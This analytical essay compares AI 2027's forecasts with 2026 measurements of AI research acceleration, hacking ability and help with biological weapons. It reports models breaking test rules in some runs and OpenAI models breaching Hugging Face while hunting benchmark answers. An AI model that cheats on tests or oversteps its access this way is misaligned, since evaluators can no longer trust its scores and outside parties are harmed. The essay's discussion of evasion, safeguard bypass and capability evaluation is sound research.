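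The doubling includes progress from computing power, which AI 2027's multiplier excludes, so it isn't equivalent to a multiplier of 2. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI 2027 attributes half of progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so this speedup requires a multiplier of about 2.6. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be slightly ahead of the story. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also puts Anthropic several months ahead. The uncertainty is large, though. METR's low figure of 1.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.5, which OpenBrain has in early 2026. METR's high figure of 3 gives about 4.2, roughly the level of the superhuman coder.

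Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely largely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too.

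The findings matter for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) In August, Anthropic's risk report put its models below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

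Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis, so Anthropic was not saying that AI had already doubled the pace.

### Do coding scores predict automated research?

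Much of AI research resembles a coding benchmark, because researchers try to make a script run faster or lower a model's error rate, and a computer can score both. An AI that works on such problems for days without help could take over a large share of the experiments. Results on real work are also improving. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. METR says that index scores have at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

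Critics reply that scores on checkable tasks should rise faster than general ability, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. Such an index can evidently miss skills that these jobs require.

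By Naam's calculation, extrapolating METR's trend to September 2026 gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. This comparison could understate AI's ability, because some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system could barely reach 80%, and its horizon would be almost meaningless. Impossible tasks are less likely to explain the low success rates on ordinary jobs. At OpenAI, agents completed only 35% of the jobs that involved launching a training run.

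METR's assessment of Anthropic can't settle the argument, because the index behind it consists mainly of checkable tasks. A critic could accept that Anthropic's scores are rising twice as fast and still doubt that its research is progressing twice as fast. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined work. AI 2027 partly agrees with the critics, since it allows only a fourfold gain from perfect coding and requires research taste for anything beyond that. The disagreement is about how soon AI will acquire that taste. McCandlish interprets METR's evidence to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that progress could speed up further by default.

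## How is hacking ability measured?

Hacking is fairly easy to score automatically, because an attack either reaches its target or fails. Choosing a realistic target is harder. *AI 2027* based its hacking forecast on puzzles from hacking contests, and the best models can now solve almost all of them. Testers have since switched to simulated company networks and flaws in widely used software.

### Capture-the-flag contests and Cybench

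In a capture-the-flag contest, teams of hackers compete to solve security puzzles. The organisers hide a secret string of text, called a flag, in a program, file or server with at least one deliberate weakness. A team proves that it found and used the weakness by submitting the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turns such puzzles into a benchmark for AI. It contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, covering six areas that include cryptography, web security and forensics (the analysis of digital evidence). For each task, the AI receives a description, some files and a computer on which it can run commands. It scores 1 if it produces the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

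Zhang and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is more objective than the points organisers assign before a contest, but a typical professional would need longer than the fastest team.

The best of the eight models in the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The models were better at single steps than at whole attacks. When the researchers split the tasks into questions about each step, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 47% on the questions but solved only 10% of the tasks. The setup also affected scores. A more flexible command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% when it had three attempts,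 but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%.

Scores stayed low through 2024 and then rose rapidly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top score at 82% in November 2025. Some later results cover only part of the 40 tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first ones. By June 2026 the benchmark was essentially saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

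### From a contest score to a hacking horizon

To keep measuring progress after Cybench scores reach 100%, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background supplement to *AI 2027*, uses a "hacking horizon". An AI's hacking horizon is the time *T* for which it can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team time *T*, without costing more than the team would.

The method starts by fitting a logistic curve to Cybench scores. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out near its maximum:

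score = 100% / (1 + exp(−k (t − t₀)))

Here *t* is the date, *t₀* is the date when the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. Dean puts OpenBrain's best internal model at 40% in December 2024 and 80% in December 2025, with ten attempts allowed per task. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 96% in December 2026, while Dean's table lists 100% for that date.

Dean then converts the score into a length of time. An AI that scores 100% can solve tasks with first solve times of up to 25 hours. Dean treats near-perfect success on contest tasks as equivalent to 50% success on hacking tasks in general, because contest tasks have clearer goals. Contest tasks also always have a solution, whereas real attackers run into dead ends. To account for these dead ends, Dean assumes that a team typically has to try about five equally long approaches before one works, and divides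 the 25 hours by five. A perfect Cybench score therefore corresponds to a hacking horizon of five hours.

Beyond that point there are no Cybench scores to use, so Dean extrapolates with the AI R&D progress multiplier, on the assumption that hacking ability rises with the speed of AI research. OpenBrain's figures roughly follow a simple rule, where *H* is the horizon in hours and *m* is the multiplier:

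H ≈ 5 × (m / 2)^1.7

Under this rule, each doubling of the multiplier makes the horizon about 3.2 times longer. At OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier of 25, the rule gives a horizon of 366 hours, compared with 400 in Dean's table.

Finally, Dean converts the horizon into "top-hacker-equivalents", the number of leading experts an AI could replace on tasks that take them a given time. A horizon of 400 hours for five people is 2,000 person-hours, which equals 250 experts working an eight-hour day or 10 experts working 200 hours.

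### Checking the table

The same calculation should reproduce Dean's other entries. Both companies come out below one expert in December 2024, as they should. These are the later dates:

| Company and date | Hacking horizon | Experts for 8 hours: recalculated | Experts for 8 hours: Dean | Experts for 200 hours: recalculated | Experts for 200 hours: Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, Dec 2025 | 50 minutes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | <1 |
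| OpenBrain, Dec 2026 | 5 hours | 3.1 | 3 | 0.13 | <1 |
| OpenBrain, Apr 2027 | 24 hours | 15 | 15 | 0.6 | <1 |
| OpenBrain, Aug 2027 | 400 hours | 250 | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenBrain, Dec 2027 | 200,000 hours | 125,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| DeepCent, Dec 2025 | 12 minutes | 0.13 | <1 | 0.01 | <1 |
| DeepCent, Dec 2026 | 2 hours | 1.3 | 2 | 0.05 | <1 |
| DeepCent, Apr 2027 | 10 hours | 6.3 | 15 | 0.25 | <1 |
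| DeepCent, Aug 2027 | 100 hours | 63 | 60 | 2.5 | 3 |
| DeepCent, Dec 2027 | 4,000 hours | 2,500 | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |

Most of the differences are due to rounding, but a few are too large to explain that way. DeepCent's April 2027 figure should be about 6 experts, not 15. Fifteen is the correct figure for OpenBrain on that date, so it may have been copied to DeepCent by mistake. Both of DeepCent's December 2027 figures are twice what they should be and would fit a horizon of 8,000 hours, so Dean may have changed the horizon without updating the rest. OpenBrain's 6,000 for that month should be 5,000.

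These errors hardly affect the story, because OpenBrain stays far ahead either way. The supplement also describes 200 hours as both a work week and a month. A month is closer, since 200 hours is five 40-hour weeks.

### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Dean defines the hacking horizon at 50% success but top-hacker-equivalents at 95%, and converts one to the other without adjusting for the difference. This is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, the 95% horizon is a thirtieth of the 50% horizon. OpenBrain's 400 hours in August 2027 would shrink to about 13, and the AI would replace about 8 experts for a day instead of 250. Nobody knows the right slope for a future hacking system, but leaving out the adjustment means assuming that the 95% horizon is as long as the 50% horizon.

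The fivefold correction makes sense if real targets are harder than contest tasks of the same length, but Dean's reason for it isn't quite right. If a team tries five approaches for five hours each and the last one succeeds, the hacking horizon, as defined, includes all 25 hours. Dividing by five counts only the time spent on the approach that worked.

Another error may partly cancel this one. Dean treats a first solve time as the work of five people, but contest teams often split up to work on several puzzles at once. If one person solved the 25-hour task, it took 25 person-hours, the same total as Dean's five-hour horizon for five people.

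The method also relies on people and time being interchangeable, so that 250 experts can do in one day what 10 experts can do in 25. Dean is unsure about this, but assumes that the advantages and disadvantages of larger teams cancel out. Nobody could run the test for the largest figures, because a horizon of 200,000 hours is about a century of full-time work for a five-person team.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later applied METR's time horizon method to hacking, and its results can be compared with the early part of the forecast. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of 291 tasks, with human completion times that ten security professionals helped to calibrate. The best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours. This is fairly close to Dean's forecast for December 2025, which was 50 minutes for five people, or 4.2 person-hours. But many of Lyptus' tasks also come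 from contests, and dividing by five to correct for this would reduce its figure to about 40 minutes.

### What replaced Cybench

Longer sets of tasks gave testers more room to measure improvement, but only briefly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus' hacking horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Peters (2025) acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* that all the longer tasks in an earlier estimate of this kind came from contests. Such a trend may not apply to the rest of an attacker's work.

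The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on its own suite of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that the 80% horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend.

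AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It had a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. AISI keeps the budget low because, without a cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI must attack from start to finish. A contest puzzle usually tests one skill, while a range requires the AI to plan many steps and carry what it learns from one machine to the next. These are AISI's main range results from 2026:

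| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, or about 20 hours for human experts | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The newer Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

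Evaluators can also give partial credit on ranges. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Counting only full completions would have given a score of 3 to none, without showing how close the older model was. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

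AISI's Zero Energy cybersecurity test requires models to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without further guidance. AISI spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the results AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

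The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. The results therefore measure what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, and are weak evidence of whether they could get in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had also turned off the models' own safeguards and, for technical reasons, one standard Windows protection.

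### Why the absence of defenders matters

None of these three ranges had a security team watching the network. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to alerts. The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a defended network, a single conspicuous mistake may end an attack. On these ranges, a model could keep trying until something worked, so its score partly reflects persistence.

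Even a small chance of being stopped at each step can greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping it at each one. An attacker who would otherwise always succeed then finishes only 52% of the time. If the chance is 5%, the attacker finishes 19% of the time. In real attacks, the chance varies from step to step.

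Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at avoiding detection than at other parts of an attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had an average success rate of 100% on separate tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% in evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since Zero Energy lacked some of the protections of a fully hardened network.

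The range results are still relevant even though the ranges lacked defenders, because many organisations have weak defences too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He adds that the test provides no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

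Scores on these tests can also be too low or too high for other reasons. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on its Zero Energy results. Models can also inflate their scores by breaking a test's rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. It also links this behaviour to an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI models looking for the solution to a benchmark. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this July breach as inadvertent.

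### Finding flaws in real software

Tests on real software need to separate the ability to find a flaw from the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Most newer benchmarks measure the second. ExploitGym, for example, gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws and checks whether it can use each to take control of the program. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so a score of about 65% may be the highest possible.

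Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models had been hard to see on older benchmarks such as Cybench because both scored close to the maximum.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to this effort. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if organisations had spent as much on using them.

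Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Because curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, these results can't show how the model performs on ordinary code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people a great deal of work.

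### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is another test of whether AI can find weaknesses that experts have missed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two findings that its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used encryption cipher. Neither finding affects systems now in use.

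Outsiders can check the HAWK result more easily than the AES result. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it works. The AES result is a theoretical saving, so nobody can confirm it just by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

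OpenAI and Anthropic announced the most serious finding so far on 5 December 2026. According to their joint statement, researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The two companies made their discoveries separately. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography are unaffected, because they rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

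These discoveries are stronger evidence of what AI can contribute than any contest score, because no organiser planted the weaknesses and no answer key existed. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the findings are hard to quantify because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, for good security reasons, and they don't explain in their statement how much of the work the models did without human help. To calculate a success rate or a horizon, a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts failed and what the successful ones cost.

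## How is help with biological weapons measured?

Evaluators cannot directly test how much an AI would help someone make a biological weapon. A model can attack a simulated company network without harming anyone, but a test in which people made a real biological weapon would be illegal and could cause the disaster evaluators want to prevent. Instead, they test harmless work that needs similar skills, or separate parts of the dangerous work, and use the results to judge how much an AI would help with the whole process.

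Researchers commonly use five indirect measures of help with biological weapons. Knowledge tests consist of biology questions, and in troubleshooting tests the model must explain why a laboratory experiment went wrong. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work on a problem with several steps. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what it gives them. Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. These trials come closest to showing how much AI adds to what people could do without it, but most assess only a written answer or plan.

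### Written tests

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. The chance of guessing correctly at random ranges from one in 16 with 4 statements to one in 1,024 with 10. The specialists who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues.

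In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any specialist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in mid-2026. Models can still score higher on the test, but human scores are no longer close enough to theirs to show how far ahead of specialists a new model is in practice. Epoch AI found that most other public question tests in this area were already saturated.

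Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. A model usually gets zero for a question it refuses to answer, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. SecureBio also calculates a score from only the questions a model answered, but those questions may be easier than the rest, and there may be few of them. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of the questions in one test about high-risk viruses, so this second score is based on less than a tenth of the test. Developers can avoid this problem by giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

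### Agent tasks and red-teaming

Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a piece of work from start to finish. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific paper about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions performed 82% as well as the originals on average. All of this work happens on a computer, where models are strongest.

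Refusals are misleading here too, because in SecureBio's tests GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then submitted a partly correct answer. Counting only refusals would make the model look safer than it was, and scoring every refusal as zero would make it look less capable than it was.

Red-teaming can cover problems that no fixed test includes. Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. SecureBio's staff later examined GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, though a human still had to make up for its poor judgment. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5, two biology experts rated the model as at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

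Expert ratings are good evidence of whether a model's advice is correct, but much weaker evidence of whether a beginner could follow it, because experts fill in missing steps without noticing and spot errors that a beginner would act on.

### The main uplift trials

Two trials from February 2026 tested novices and reached very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had them work in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them written questions and computer tasks. Anthropic's June 2026 trials of Mythos 5 involved trained biologists.

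| Trial | People | Comparison | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, written and computer tasks | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic, defensive planning exercise | 6 pairs, each a biologist and an AI specialist | Specialist against generalist biologists, all with AI | 2 of 3 generalist pairs beat all 3 specialist pairs | Too few pairs for a useful interval |
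| Anthropic, misuse planning exercise | 5 teams of three | Teams' own ratings of the help | Moderate to high help at most stages; critical gaps in every plan | Too few teams for a useful interval |

The laboratory trial is the largest of its kind. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. Staff gave them goals and a fully stocked laboratory but no instructions.

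Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Both groups could search the web and watch videos, and the AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Its main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

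Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Its clearest gain was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Those who succeeded with AI also did so about six days sooner. In a statistical model that combined all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people finished, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

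Specialists had taken four of the eight tests in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and novices with AI outscored them on three. But the specialists had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants mostly did one computer task each. Even so, the gain is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

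### Why do written scores not carry over to the laboratory?

One reason is that specialists write the test questions. They know which details matter and state the problem in the correct terms, so the model only has to answer. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know what went wrong, what to ask or whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this even on written tasks, where AI alone often scored higher than novices using it. The novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

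Laboratory work also takes physical skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People learn how to keep equipment sterile, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from a written description.

In a task that involved choosing the correct pieces of DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner than people without it but were no more likely to order the right things. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

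Poor use of AI may explain part of the gap, since participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more practice might help less than expected unless it taught people to ask better questions.

Newer models score higher on written tests, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of 2026. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio have built a test in which GPT-5 proposes and refines ideas for real laboratory work. Such a test can show whether the ideas are good, but not whether a beginner could carry them out. The laboratory results for novices therefore describe models that are more than a year old and could be out of date.

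### Novices and experts

AI can help a novice make something that experts already know how to make, and it can help an expert work faster or do something new. A model can be much better at one than the other. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model.

An early OpenAI trial, published in January 2024, compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial suggests but doesn't establish that experts benefit more.

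In Anthropic's defensive exercise, six pairs each had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists, yet the two best plans came from generalists. If all the pairs were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are too few to confirm it.

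Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The average estimate was 72.5 days, which implies that the pairs worked about 36 times as fast with AI. However, no group did the exercise without AI, so the speed-up depends on the graders' guesses. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up work, as the developers in METR's coding trial did when they thought it had made them faster.

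In the misuse exercise, each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high help from the AI at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic calls these teams "non-expert", although each included a biologist with a doctorate. Hong and colleagues used "novice" for people with almost no laboratory experience, half of whom studied biology or a related field. The novices who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests came from subjects such as English and philosophy. A headline that AI helps "non-experts" could refer to any of these groups. A result for one group is weak evidence about the others, because the beginners in the Active Site trial were held back by a lack of practical skills that a trained biologist already has.

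Companies make a similar distinction in their overall verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give unskilled people only limited help, but was unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise.

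### The test in *AI 2027*

In the story *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator gets Agent-3-mini in July 2027, a week before its release, retrains it on biological weapons data, and asks it for detailed instructions that an amateur could use. *AI 2027* describes the result as "scarily effective". The government concludes that the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation if terrorists obtained it.

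This kind of elicitation goes further than testing a helpful-only version, which reveals knowledge already in the model but adds none. But there is no mention in the story of amateurs following the instructions, a comparison group or a score. The evaluator seems to have judged the instructions by reading them, much as red-teamers do today.

The timing in the story is realistic. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days before its release, which is too short for a laboratory trial. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. Evaluators with only a week must rely on written evidence, and in the only large trial with novices, this evidence poorly predicted what they could do in a laboratory. The government's conclusion in the story could still be right, because Agent-3-mini is far more capable than the models of 2025, but the test described would not be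 enough to support it.

### Expert estimates of pandemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

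Most participants didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. This doesn't mean that experts now put the risk at 1.5%, because they may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was.

A second survey supports this explanation. After o3's result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panel was different and the definition also counted outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars, but it shows no sign of a fivefold increase. The survey counts both accidental and deliberate releases, so AI misuse is only part of the total.

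Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and experienced forecasters were closest, with 16%. The virologists' expertise apparently didn't help them judge how hard beginners would find the work.

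The 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the results. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The answers behind the medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

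These estimates depend almost as much on safeguards as on AI ability. In the Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead builds an estimate from test results. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a fairly complex virus by ten percentage points and also gives significant help with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the paper equates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on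 how deadly a rare event would be. The Active Site trial found no such increase in ability, at least with mid-2025 models.

Surveys of AI risk in general can give much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 272 AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% over five years. That category is far broader than pandemics, and a financial loss of over 100 billion dollars is enough to count as a catastrophe.

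### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

People who think the tests overstate the danger can point to the gap between written scores and laboratory results. Even the laboratory trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, combine the steps and avoid getting caught.

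Company classifications can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In June, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could give significant help with known weapons, so it applied the safeguards for a model that could. This is a reasonable precaution, but a company's decision to add safeguards isn't proof of a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise treats the whole GPT-5.6 family, including its smallest model, as highly capable in biology.

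The opposite view is that the trials test the wrong people with the wrong models. Attackers could have more training, time and motivation than the paid volunteers, most of whom were undergraduates. They could also use AI tools made for biology, which Hong and colleagues expect to make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. Safeguards may not stop them either, since about 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models. Anthropic believes that if the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, failed, the model could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find elsewhere.

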